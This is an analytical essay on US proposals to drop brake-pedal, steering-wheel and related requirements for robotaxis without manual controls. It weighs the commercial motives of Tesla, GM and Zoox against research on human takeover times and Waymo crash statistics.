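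NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) applies the same reasoning to defrosters and wipers. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would keep the tire placard but let a manufacturer put it on the left if the vehicle has no driver's side. Passengers and mechanics would still have the information. The change would save the company almost no money, but it would make clear where the label goes.

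All these exceptions apply only to vehicles without manual driving controls. NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with such controls must continue to meet every existing requirement, even if it also has an ADS. That makes sense for a car that someone may drive, but it also makes a steering wheel more expensive to keep. A company that wanted a wheel only so that its staff could move a stranded robotaxi would also have to fit the brake pedal, mirrors and gear display, while a competitor without a wheel could eventually leave them all out. The amendments would give companies a financial reason to drop the wheel even if they saw some use for it. A remote control for people outside the vehicle might avoid the problem, because the definition of manual controls covers only those that an occupant can use.

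### Measuring the brakes without a pedal

FMVSS 135 dates from 1995. In *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*, Shete (2026), a vehicle safety specialist, writes that the standard assumes a person will press a physical brake pedal. NHTSA calls stopping distance the standard's primary safety purpose. It says its proposed amendment would keep the stopping-distance requirements and remove unnecessary costs "without detriment to vehicle safety".

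Omitting the pedal is harder to justify than omitting the gear display. NHTSA can show that a gear display is useless in a vehicle without driving controls. But the pedal is itself a driving control, and a vehicle qualifies for the exception partly by not having one. The lack of controls can't show that a pedal would be useless, so NHTSA needs a separate reason. It says that a passenger might press the pedal by mistake or on purpose.

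The standard currently measures stopping distance from the point where someone applies force to the brake pedal. For a car without a pedal, NHTSA would measure from the point where the ADS sends an electronic braking command. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency considers the two functionally equivalent.

They are equivalent for a brake test because both exclude the time needed to notice a hazard and decide to brake, and both include any delay in the brakes themselves. If an electronic command takes 0.2 seconds to produce braking force, a car at 100 km/h (62 mph) travels 5.6 meters in that time, and the test includes those meters in the stopping distance. Sidley reports that NHTSA acknowledges its proposal does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario".

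The current procedure also specifies how hard the tester presses the brake pedal. For vehicles without a pedal, NHTSA would use the brake input the manufacturer specifies. That gives the manufacturer some influence over the test, but the vehicle must still stop within the same distance.

In an earlier notice, NHTSA (2019) listed six possible ways to test a vehicle without controls:

- Let the ADS drive normally.
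- Use a test mode that carries out preprogrammed maneuvers.
- Use a test mode with an external controller.
- Run a simulation.
- Review the manufacturer's technical documents.
- Test a surrogate vehicle that has human controls.

The surrogate resembles the temporary controls that NHTSA later asked Tesla about.

An external controller may be acceptable for a test, but the proposal requires on-board braking, including for the parking brake, so a vehicle could not depend on an external controller in traffic. If it did, it could lose the ability to brake whenever it lost its connection. The wording appears to allow an additional remote stop, provided that the vehicle can brake without it.

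NHTSA would also drop an old requirement that the parking brake be a friction brake. An earlier standard assumed that drivers might need it in an emergency if the main brakes failed. The agency considers the requirement unnecessary with modern technology and would allow other mechanisms, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope and stay engaged by mechanical means alone. The change would apply to conventional cars as well, so part of the proposal's saving is unrelated to automation.

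One part of the proposal adds a requirement that, in a vehicle without manual controls, the brake warning light be visible from every seat, not just the driver's. Sidley reports that NHTSA's tentative reason is that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. A passenger who sees the warning before a trip can get out. During the trip, the information is useful only if the passenger has some way to make the vehicle stop.

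### An expected stop control that nobody has to provide

NHTSA expects manufacturers to give passengers a way to tell the vehicle to stop, but its proposal does not require one. When Jalopnik asked about this for *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, an agency representative pointed to a passage that states the expectation and says the method would probably vary by manufacturer. In a footnote, the agency says it is "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should request a stop or how the automated driving system should respond. It plans to use its defect powers for now and a performance standard later.

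NHTSA has a reasonable case for waiting to regulate how a car responds to a stop request. Choosing where and how quickly to stop is a driving decision, and a badly written rule could make a car halt in a dangerous place. But NHTSA could require some means of requesting a stop, as the EU already does, and leave the response to the manufacturer for now.

Cost is a weak reason to leave out a stop button. If a button cost $20 per vehicle, preventing one death per 500,000 vehicles would justify the expense, assuming a value of $10 million per life. The argument that a pedal is a needless expense therefore gives little support for omitting both the pedal and the button.

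AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce vehicle safety laws in the United States and Canada, opposed removing manual brakes at this stage and wrote that first responders have long used such controls to handle vehicles in emergencies. It asked NHTSA to settle how on-board braking and passenger stops would work together before amending the standard. It also agreed that remote braking should not be the only braking method, and wanted remote operators to hold suitable driving credentials.

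AAMVA disputes the premise that only a driver needs the controls. But its letter includes no figures on how often responders have needed a brake pedal, and a pedal without a steering wheel would do little to help them move a car. The objection supports requiring some means of control for responders more clearly than it supports keeping the pedal.

### What is final, and the program NHTSA dropped

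As of early December 2026, the 2022 rule appears to be the only one of these amendments that NHTSA has finalized. At the end of July, NHTSA still described the changes on gear displays, wipers, placards and brakes as proposals, and the rest as intentions. NHTSA (2026) then extended the comment period on brakes by 30 days at the request of Varnum, a law firm. AAMVA sent its objection on August 26.

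The changes could take effect soon after NHTSA adopts them. A new standard normally cannot take effect for at least 180 days, but the agency can shorten the delay for good cause. It has proposed making the gear-display amendment effective immediately, since companies need no time to prepare when a requirement is removed.

While proposing to relax the brake rule, NHTSA also dropped a plan for closer oversight. In late June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary program of independent safety assessments that it had proposed on January 15, 2025 (NHTSA, 2025).

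Companies that joined AV STEP would have reported to NHTSA and disclosed information to the public in return for possible exemptions from the standards. The agency had hoped to use the program to oversee a large share of automated driving, but concluded from the comments that participation would be "minimal". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit of joining for most potential applicants. Commenters also disagreed about how the program would fit with state rules, and some had doubts about the independent assessors.

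A voluntary program has to offer something that companies can't get more easily elsewhere. Companies could already deploy cars with conventional controls without joining AV STEP. For cars without those controls, they could apply for an ordinary exemption, and NHTSA had promised to decide those applications faster. Once the amendments are final, those cars will not need an exemption. AV STEP's main incentive was therefore disappearing as NHTSA carried out its other plans.

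The National Safety Council wanted to solve the problem by making the program mandatory, because it did not think companies should run unproven technology on public roads. The prospect of few volunteers is a good reason to drop a voluntary program, but not a mandatory one. The Alliance was also weighing costs and benefits to the companies that might take part. When NHTSA argues that a brake pedal is a needless cost, it has to consider benefits to everyone on the road, and by that measure a reporting program could be worth having even if no company gained from it.

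## What companies gain by leaving the controls out

NHTSA estimated savings for the whole country, but a company deciding whether to fit a steering wheel considers its own finances. Commercial pressure to remove a control is any gain in profit, sales or company value that the company expects from leaving it out, apart from the effect on safety. This pressure exists whether removal makes the car safer, more dangerous or neither.

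A company that leaves the controls out might spend less on parts, improve the cabin or simplify the design. It might also hope to build far more vehicles, please its investors or keep up with foreign rivals.

### The saving per mile

In January 2026, Musk told investors that the whole design of the Cybercab, which has no manual controls, aimed to minimize the full cost per mile of autonomous driving, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He expected each car to work 50 or 60 hours a week, compared with 10 or 11 for a car that a person drives.

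Such heavy use is a reason to build durable seats and motors, but not to omit a steering wheel. Tesla also gave no figures showing how much the omission saves. Vaibhav Taneja, its chief financial officer, said on the same call that revenue and cost per mile were "not meaningful to discuss at the moment", because the fleet was new and still doing a lot of testing.

NHTSA estimates that leaving out manual controls saves $995 per vehicle. A car that works 55 hours a week at an average of 20 mph (32 km/h) covers about 57,000 miles a year and reaches 200,000 miles in three and a half years. Over that distance, the saving is roughly half a cent per mile.

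| Miles over the robotaxi's life | Saving per mile | Saving on a five-mile trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| 200,000 | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 300,000 | 0.33 cents | 1.7 cents |

Inflation since 2018 would raise the $995 to roughly $1,300, which is still less than a cent per mile over 200,000 miles. Robotaxis also drive empty between trips. If half of the 200,000 miles earned no fare, the original $995 would come to one cent per paid mile.

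Removing the driver saves far more than removing the controls. If a driver costs $20 an hour and the car averages 20 mph, the driver costs $1 a mile, or 200 times the half-cent for the controls. A robotaxi company doesn't keep the whole dollar, because it still has to pay remote assistants, cleaners and technicians. But it needs those people, and can save the driver's wage, whether or not the car has a steering wheel.

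The controls matter more to a manufacturer, which pays for them up front. The $995 is about 3% of the Cybercab's $29,990 price. Tesla's Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's third-quarter 2026 results. At that rate, leaving out the controls would save about $124 million a year, or $31 million a quarter.

Tesla's operating profit that quarter was $718 million. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it had fallen 56% in a year as spending on AI and the company's Optimus robot rose. The saving would equal about 4% of that profit, so Tesla has a financial reason to want it even though passengers would hardly notice it in their fares.

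### Why GM chose the car with pedals

GM found that a car with controls could be cheaper. In GM's *Q2 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024), Barra said that switching from the Origin to the Bolt would lower the cost per vehicle and give Cruise a simpler "path to scale". Automotive Dive reports that she also told analysts that adding self-driving equipment to the Bolt would let GM get more from its existing investment in that model.

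GM also needed to save money. It had lost more than $8 billion on Cruise since 2017, and halting the Origin brought a further charge of $583 million, according to The Daily Upside.

A manufacturer has to recover the development costs of a purpose-built robotaxi from sales of that vehicle alone, while a converted Bolt shares many of those costs with ordinary Bolts. Suppose that designing and tooling a new vehicle costs $500 million more than adapting an existing one. Spread over 5,000 vehicles, the most that a two-year exemption allows, the extra cost is $100,000 per vehicle. Over 500,000 vehicles, it falls to $1,000 per vehicle, about what removing the controls saves. At lower volumes, the new design has to make up the difference in some other way, for example by being smaller or lasting longer.

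At 125,000 cars a year, Tesla would need four years to build half a million. Axios reports that Musk's strategy depends on making Cybercabs by the millions. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he expects Tesla eventually to make far more of them than all its other vehicles combined. Large volumes would make it profitable to remove the controls, but a manufacturer doesn't have to remove them to reach those volumes. The exemption cap applies to cars without steering wheels, so a manufacturer can build as many cars with them as it can sell.

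### Cabin space and a simpler car

The Cybercab has only two seats, so a steering wheel could take up valuable room. On the January call, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said that more than 90% of vehicle miles involve one or two people. Musk thought that about 80% involved just one.

Waymo does not let its passengers sit in the driver's seat. If Tesla fitted the two-seat Cybercab with a wheel and followed the same rule, the car could carry only one passenger. Tesla could avoid this with a wheel that folds away or stops working while the automated driving system is in control, but it would have to pay for the mechanism and persuade regulators that the seat was safe. For this car, keeping the second seat is a better commercial reason to omit the wheel than saving the price of the parts.

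Zoox instead gains face-to-face seating and the ability to leave a narrow street without turning around. Its four-seat robotaxi can drive in either direction, Transport Topics reports. A fixed steering wheel would face the wrong way whenever the vehicle reversed direction, and the seat behind it would spoil the seating arrangement. The robotaxi doesn't carry more passengers than a normal five-seat car, which also has room for four if nobody sits behind the wheel.

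Tesla also hopes that passengers will enjoy the cabin. On a call in July 2026, Taneja described using the Cybercab's big screen to watch a film or hold a conference call (transcript in AllMind, 2026). A passenger in the back of a Waymo car can do much the same on a laptop. Higher fares or more repeat bookings than in a comparable car with a steering wheel would be evidence that riders value the cabin more.

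Removing the controls simplifies the vehicle less than one might expect. The automated driving system still needs motors to steer and a system to apply the brakes, so the manufacturer leaves out only the parts that let a person operate them.

Tesla has put manual controls in some Cybercabs. Musk said in July that the company had to gather driving data specific to the new chassis, using cars "retrofitted with steering wheels" and pedals. His statement answers a question NHTSA asked in its audit about temporary controls, but it doesn't show that Tesla relied on them to certify the car. The retrofits also show that a steering wheel can fit in the Cybercab, although a customer version would need matching air bags and crash tests.

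### Could these companies do business with a steering wheel?

By mid-2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 10 US cities, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. All of those rides were in cars that still have steering wheels and pedals. Zoox had 105 vehicles at about that time.

Waymo's size is strong evidence that a robotaxi company can grow large without removing the controls. It doesn't show that the service is profitable, or that a competitor with a cheaper vehicle couldn't take its customers. Transport Topics names Waymo among the companies whose purpose-built vehicles could benefit from new federal rules, so Waymo may eventually want to leave out the controls too.

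Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told Bloomberg News in October 2025 that if Tesla had to provide a steering wheel, the Cybercab "can have a steering wheel and pedals". TTNews' *Tesla May Add Steering Wheel, Pedals to Cybercab After All*, which carries the interview, also quotes her as saying that Tesla first planned the Model Y without either. The Model Y went on sale with both, and Musk now calls it the best-selling car in the world.

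Denholm was trying to win shareholders' support for Musk's pay package, so she had reason to reassure people who thought the Cybercab too risky. Musk has been much less flexible. In 2024 he called a regular $25,000 Tesla "pointless", and in January 2026 he said the Cybercab had "no fallback mechanism" and "either drives itself or it does not drive". Tesla then launched it without controls. Denholm's remark is still good evidence that the company thought a version with a wheel was possible to build and worth selling.

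Tesla's investors are divided. According to TTNews, some supported Musk's decision to put a fully autonomous car first, while others worried that Tesla could not grow without a cheaper model for ordinary drivers. A car with a steering wheel would please the second group and give Tesla something to sell if its automated driving system took longer than planned.

Tesla has asked investors to fund its move to driverless cars. It expected to spend more than $25 billion on factories, computing and other capital projects in 2026, and Taneja, its chief financial officer, said in January that it had talked to banks about borrowing against income from its robotaxi fleet. Removing the steering wheel may help Musk convince investors and lenders that Tesla is committed to this plan. That would be a commercial gain, though nobody can measure it from a balance sheet.

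Foreign competition is a weaker reason. When Baidu, which runs China's Apollo Go robotaxi service, unveiled its RT6 in 2022, it said the car could come with or without a steering wheel and would cost 250,000 yuan, then about $37,000. American companies may well need cheap robotaxis and permission to run many of them to compete with that, but they can get both without removing the steering wheel.

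### How the cap turns into political pressure

Once a company has built a factory for cars without controls, the exemption cap becomes very expensive. If Tesla were limited to 2,500 Cybercabs a year, it would use about 2% of its installed capacity. Tesla could add controls, as GM in effect did, or try to get the rules changed.

Congress has been considering the cap for almost a decade. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer, but the Senate never passed a matching bill. A 2026 bill with the same name would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls, according to Covington (2026), a law firm. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request.

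Covington said in the middle of the year that both bills were under consideration. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026.

Musk has a financial stake in this debate and influence over it. He gave more than $250 million to help re-elect President Trump and has called for a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg News' *US to Ease Rules Hindering Tesla's Self-Driving Cybercab* (2025). Tesla's shares rose 1.5% on the day NHTSA announced faster exemptions in June 2025. Investors may have thought the change was valuable to Tesla, but a rise of that size could have other causes.

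None of this shows that Musk bought the change. NHTSA began this work in 2019 and finished its first set of amendments under President Biden. Under Trump, it has opened an audit of the Cybercab.

The lobbying also involves groups that don't make cars. NHTSA received more than a hundred comments on Zoox's exemption request, according to Covington, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving was among the supporters. In an opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes for holding back safer vehicles. Trial lawyers, robotaxi companies and professional drivers all have money at stake, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't determine whether a passenger needs a brake pedal.

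Tesla may no longer need Congress to raise the cap if NHTSA finishes amending its standards. In July an analyst asked Moravy whether Tesla needed anything else from the federal government to increase Cybercab production, and he said "the short answer is no".

Musk still wants a federal law that overrides state rules on autonomous vehicles, which he described in January as potentially "a big factor" in Tesla's expansion. But the state rules also affect driverless cars with steering wheels. By July he was saying the reliability of the driving system was the only real constraint on the robotaxi business. If he is right, a steering wheel would not have slowed Tesla down much.

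NHTSA is also under pressure to deregulate. Covington explains that a January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. Dropping the brake pedal requirement helps NHTSA meet that target, while requiring a stop button could make it harder to meet. Even officials who favored both changes would therefore find it much easier to drop the pedal requirement.

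### What happened with car door handles

Electronic door handles are a comparable case. Many carmakers replaced ordinary handles with flush electronic ones, which look sleeker and slightly reduce air resistance but stop working when the car loses power. In September 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 174,000 Tesla Model Ys from 2021 after owners reported that the outside handles had stopped working. Some parents had broken a window to reach a child inside.

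China responded by requiring new cars sold there from January 2027 to have mechanical releases on both the inside and outside of their doors. Carmakers can still fit electronic handles, as long as people can open the door without them.

Chinese regulators identified something people must be able to do when the electronics fail, and required a separate way to do it. They didn't have to decide whether designers had cared more about style than safety. A similar rule for robotaxis might require an independent stop control and a way for responders to move the car, but not a steering wheel.

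Door handles are only partly comparable to driving controls. Pulling a door handle in a parked car takes no knowledge of traffic and seldom endangers anyone else, whereas a passenger who presses a brake pedal at speed may cause a crash. The history of door handles supports keeping a simple backup for an essential function, but it isn't evidence that passengers would use driving controls well.

### Telling motive from merit

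A company can have a commercial motive for a safe design. Leaving out the steering column saves a manufacturer money and also removes a part that can injure people in a crash. If the controls do more harm than good, the company's profit from leaving them out is not a reason to put them back.

The company that saves money by leaving out the controls also makes the first judgment about safety. It would bear only part of the consequences of a mistake, and a pedestrian or another driver might bear the rest. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for evidence instead of relying on the company's own conclusion.

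Anyone trying to learn why a company left out the controls could ask for the designs it rejected and the expected cost of each. A safety analysis completed before the company decided to omit the steering wheel would be stronger evidence of a safety motive than one written afterward. In its 2021 petition, Ford wanted to install driving controls and then deactivate them. Saving on parts can't explain that choice, so Ford's stated concern about safety is easier to believe.

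What a company installs in place of the controls may also indicate why it left them out. If it only wants to remove useless driver equipment, it should still be willing to pay for a stop button and a way to move a stranded car. A company that resists those too probably cares more about cost or appearance.

Judging the removal of controls on its merits requires evidence of how the same ADS performs with and without them. Tesla's retrofitted Cybercabs could provide some of this evidence. Suppose that test drivers took control 1,000 times, and that replaying each case in simulation showed they had prevented ten crashes and caused two. The controls would then have prevented a net eight crashes when used by trained staff who were watching the road. Ordinary passengers would probably prevent fewer and might cause more.

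Tesla could publish such figures without revealing how its software works. As long as its reply to NHTSA's audit stays confidential, outsiders can't check whether Tesla has good evidence that the car is safer without controls.

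## Human error: the safety case for removing the controls

A decade ago, Google wanted to leave out the steering wheel and pedals partly because occupants might try to use them to override the ADS and so make the car less safe, according to the agency's reply to the company (NHTSA, 2016). NHTSA now gives a similar reason in its brake proposal, citing "intentional or unintentional misuse" by passengers (quoted in Jalopnik). If that is right, a company should leave the controls out even if including them would cost nothing.

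The argument combines several claims:

- People stop watching the road when a car drives itself.
- If they take over, they often act too late or make the wrong move.
- They can also use a control by accident or to cause trouble.
- The ADS drives more safely than a person would.
- A driving control within a passenger's reach therefore causes more crashes than it prevents.

A manual control would seldom help users who are inattentive or slow to react, but it would do harm only if someone used it wrongly. The safety case for removing it therefore depends heavily on how often people use it accidentally or maliciously.

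### Google's commuters

In the fall of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for the freeway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves and then switched on the automation. Google told them to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew cameras were recording them.

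Some employees broke the promise anyway. One turned around to look for a laptop in the back seat while the car was going 65 mph (105 km/h). Two former Google engineers told Arkansas Online (2017) that the cameras also recorded employees climbing into the back seat and out of an open window. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* dates the filmed tests to 2013 and says the company gave up on handoffs a couple of days after someone napped.

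Google's account doesn't include the number of volunteers or lapses, so readers can't calculate a rate. But the volunteers worked for the company, had promised to watch the road and were on camera, so ordinary car owners probably wouldn't do better. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its paid operator was looking at a phone. US investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

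Google stopped relying on a person to take over. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive, which a car that needs a standby driver could not do. Its next design was a slow vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo's current cars have a steering wheel and pedals but don't rely on a standby driver either. The trial is therefore good evidence against making a commuter the fallback, but it gives little reason to prefer a car without controls to one with them, because neither design relies on a commuter.

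### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and other automated processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate a task because they think human operators are unreliable. The designers then leave the operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which may be harder than the original task.

Bainbridge's paper makes the best-known argument that automation erodes the skills of the people meant to back it up, though researchers had already raised the same concern about airline pilots. Operators who no longer control a process by hand lose their skill at it. They also lose track of what the process is doing, so in an emergency they have to work out the situation before they can act. Monitoring is difficult too, because even motivated people struggle to concentrate for long on something that hardly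 ever changes. Better automation makes these problems worse, since operators get less practice and have to handle only the unusual failures.

The argument applies strongly to driving. Someone who has taken robotaxis for ten years may have forgotten how to handle a skid, and other passengers may never have learned to drive. They would first use the controls in a situation that the automated driving system had already failed to handle.

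Bainbridge recommended practice, training and displays that help people follow what the automation is doing. She did not conclude that designers should take away the operator's controls. A robotaxi company can't expect passengers to train for a ride, so it has a good reason not to depend on their driving. But pressing a stop button takes hardly any skill, so there is little for a passenger to forget.

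### How long a takeover takes

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how quickly people respond when an automated car prompts them to take over driving. It defines takeover time as the interval between the prompt and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

One analysis in the review covers 520 takeover cases from the literature. The studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car travels about 38 meters in that time. A minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a car that allowed only the average time would give these drivers too little time.

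Drivers may not be fully in control when they make their first deliberate movement. Google's 2015 account cites a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a NHTSA study from the same year, some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond and take control. At 65 mph, a car covers almost 500 meters (about 0.3 miles) in 17 seconds.

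Takeover times also depend on conditions. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, and their mean times averaged only 1.14 seconds, perhaps because the people in the driver's seat expected trouble. Liang and colleagues warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where researchers do much of this work.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a typical simulator study, tested 30 people in 18 scenarios that varied the visibility, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how that vehicle accelerated or braked. Participants took 3.12 seconds on average to react. In the critical scenarios most braked, which is usually a sensible response, so the participants had more trouble with timing than with choosing what to do.

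A crash after a late handover is not always evidence of human error, because the car is sometimes more at fault than the driver. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* found that the takeover request came about half a second before the car left its lane. Hardly anyone could respond in time. Liang and colleagues found that earlier requests improve the outcome up to a point, but very early ones can seem like false alarms.

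### From standby drivers to passengers

Passengers would have a harder task than the drivers in these studies. If an ADS fails to detect a pedestrian, it won't issue a takeover request, so a passenger has to notice the danger unprompted. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control (2026)* reproduced this kind of silent failure by having a simulated car head toward a motorcycle without warning, but its participants were supervising drivers with instructions to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. A robotaxi passenger has no such duty and may be asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the car door.

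Experiments on passengers are fewer and less conclusive. In *Want a Ride?* (2024), Del Re, Sauer and colleagues gave 12 people other things to do while they rode in an automated car on a real road course or field site. The participants' attitudes toward automated driving did not affect how they intervened or where they looked, which is a reason not to use opinion surveys to predict how people will use a control. But 12 people are far too few to estimate how often an intervention would prevent or cause a crash.

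A passenger's unease may also be a poor guide to how well the ADS is working. *A Transparency Paradox? (2024)* tested the hypothesis that passengers would feel more like taking over as the car's perception errors increased. It found no significant difference between a low-error and a high-error version that gave equally specific explanations. If people want control about as much in both cases, some will intervene needlessly and others will fail to intervene when they should.

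Passengers notice some errors. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that a car carrying Elliot Slade drove through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 and then sped up. Slade needed no training to see that something was wrong. A brake pedal might have ended the danger sooner, or it might have left the car stopped in the path of faster traffic. A request to pull over could have helped without requiring Slade to judge where to stop.

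### Two Waymo crashes in 2018

Waymo's test program had two crashes in 2018 that followed an action by the test driver. In one, in June, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California, but nobody was hurt. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, citing a report by The Information, says the driver apparently fell asleep after about an hour and switched off the automation by touching the gas pedal. The driver then did not respond to the car's alerts.

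Those details came from unnamed sources. In a statement quoted in Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018), Waymo acknowledged that the driver "disengaged from autonomous mode" and let the vehicle drift out of its lane. If the sources were right, this is a clear case of an accidental override causing a crash. Removing the pedal was one remedy, but Waymo could also have made the automation harder to switch off by accident, or had the car stop safely when the driver ignored the alerts.

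The test driver was awake in the second crash, on October 19. The minivan was in the middle of three lanes at 21 mph (34 km/h) when a car on its left began to merge into its lane. According to the accident report in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right lane, where a motorcyclist was overtaking at 28 mph (45 km/h). The minivan and motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist was injured.

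Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that the automated driving system had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation, the system avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. That is plausible, since sensors can detect objects in every direction at once, but Waymo was simulating its own product. The crash still shows that a person who sees one danger may steer into another, a mistake that a passenger who could only brake would not have made.

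Two crashes don't show how often interventions cause harm. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million test miles by then, and its drivers had also intervened to prevent crashes. According to Automotive Fleet, Google's cars recorded the circumstances whenever a test driver took over because of a perceived safety risk, and Google later replayed such events in simulation. Google's report to California for September 2014 to November 2015 identified 13 cases, in about 424,000 miles, in which the car would have hit an object if the driver hadn't acted, including two in which the object was a traffic cone.

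Drivers made 13 rescues in about 423,000 miles, or about 31 per million miles. The rate fell quickly as the software improved, from 8 in 53,000 miles in late 2014 to 5 in 370,000 miles in 2015. These were trained drivers watching an early system, so the figures are little guide to what passengers could do in a robotaxi today. They do show that a company can count its rescues, and it could count harmful takeovers in the same way.

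### Riders who misbehave

Robotaxi passengers sometimes behave recklessly. In June 2026, teenagers hung out of the windows of a moving Waymo car in rush-hour traffic, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy Santa Monica traffic* (2026). In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, Neuman (2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and called the police after two 15-year-olds allegedly drank and fired toy guns from it.

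Open windows, alcohol and toy guns made these rides dangerous, and all are equally possible in a car without a steering wheel. The rides are evidence that some passengers would misuse a control, perhaps by grabbing the wheel for fun, but they don't show how many would. The most useful data would be how many times per million trips passengers touch the driving controls of a moving robotaxi, and what happens next.

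The harm from malicious use also depends on what the control does. A sharp turn of the wheel at speed could send the car into oncoming traffic, which is a strong reason not to let passengers steer, whether they are drunk teenagers or sober adults in a panic. A sudden stop could cause a rear-end crash, while a request to pull over would mostly waste time.

### How safely driverless fleets drive

The best evidence that an ADS can drive more safely than people comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

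| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In absolute terms, Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The company takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires, and the human figures from police reports and state mileage data. It leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Kusano and colleagues used the same method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles.

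In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurers' research group IIHS, independent researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They read crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Through 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

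Waymo's cars are newer than most, which could explain part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* summarizes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with the latest human-driven cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

The injury figures make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because many of the cars carry nobody who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes above a severity threshold across several companies. People were injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap.

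Companies also write their own crash narratives, which can affect how others judge the crash. Jang used an AI model to determine from the narratives which vehicle struck the other. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way. The IIHS researchers also relied on narratives and may have had the same problem.

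The average safety record of human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers. That average is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing today's traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

These weaknesses are too small to overturn the main finding that Waymo's ADS has far fewer crashes than human drivers on the streets where both drive. But Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals, so the data can't show what removing them would do. The data also don't establish that Zoox's or Tesla's system is as safe. Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison to Waymo because it publishes its mileage, and they caution that the results may not apply to other companies.

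### Rescues against harmful interventions

Crash data can still help estimate what a passenger's brake pedal would do. On safety grounds, the pedal is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. If the crashes it prevents are as severe as the crashes it causes, that means comparing the number of each per million miles.

Some of the inputs are available for Waymo, and the others are unknown.

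| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | Waymo, through June 2026 |
| Share in which the ADS was or may have been the main contributor | 16% | 10 of 64 crashes in the IIHS study |
| Share with someone aboard | 52% | 33 of 64 crashes in the IIHS study |
| Share of those that a passenger would prevent by braking | Unknown | |
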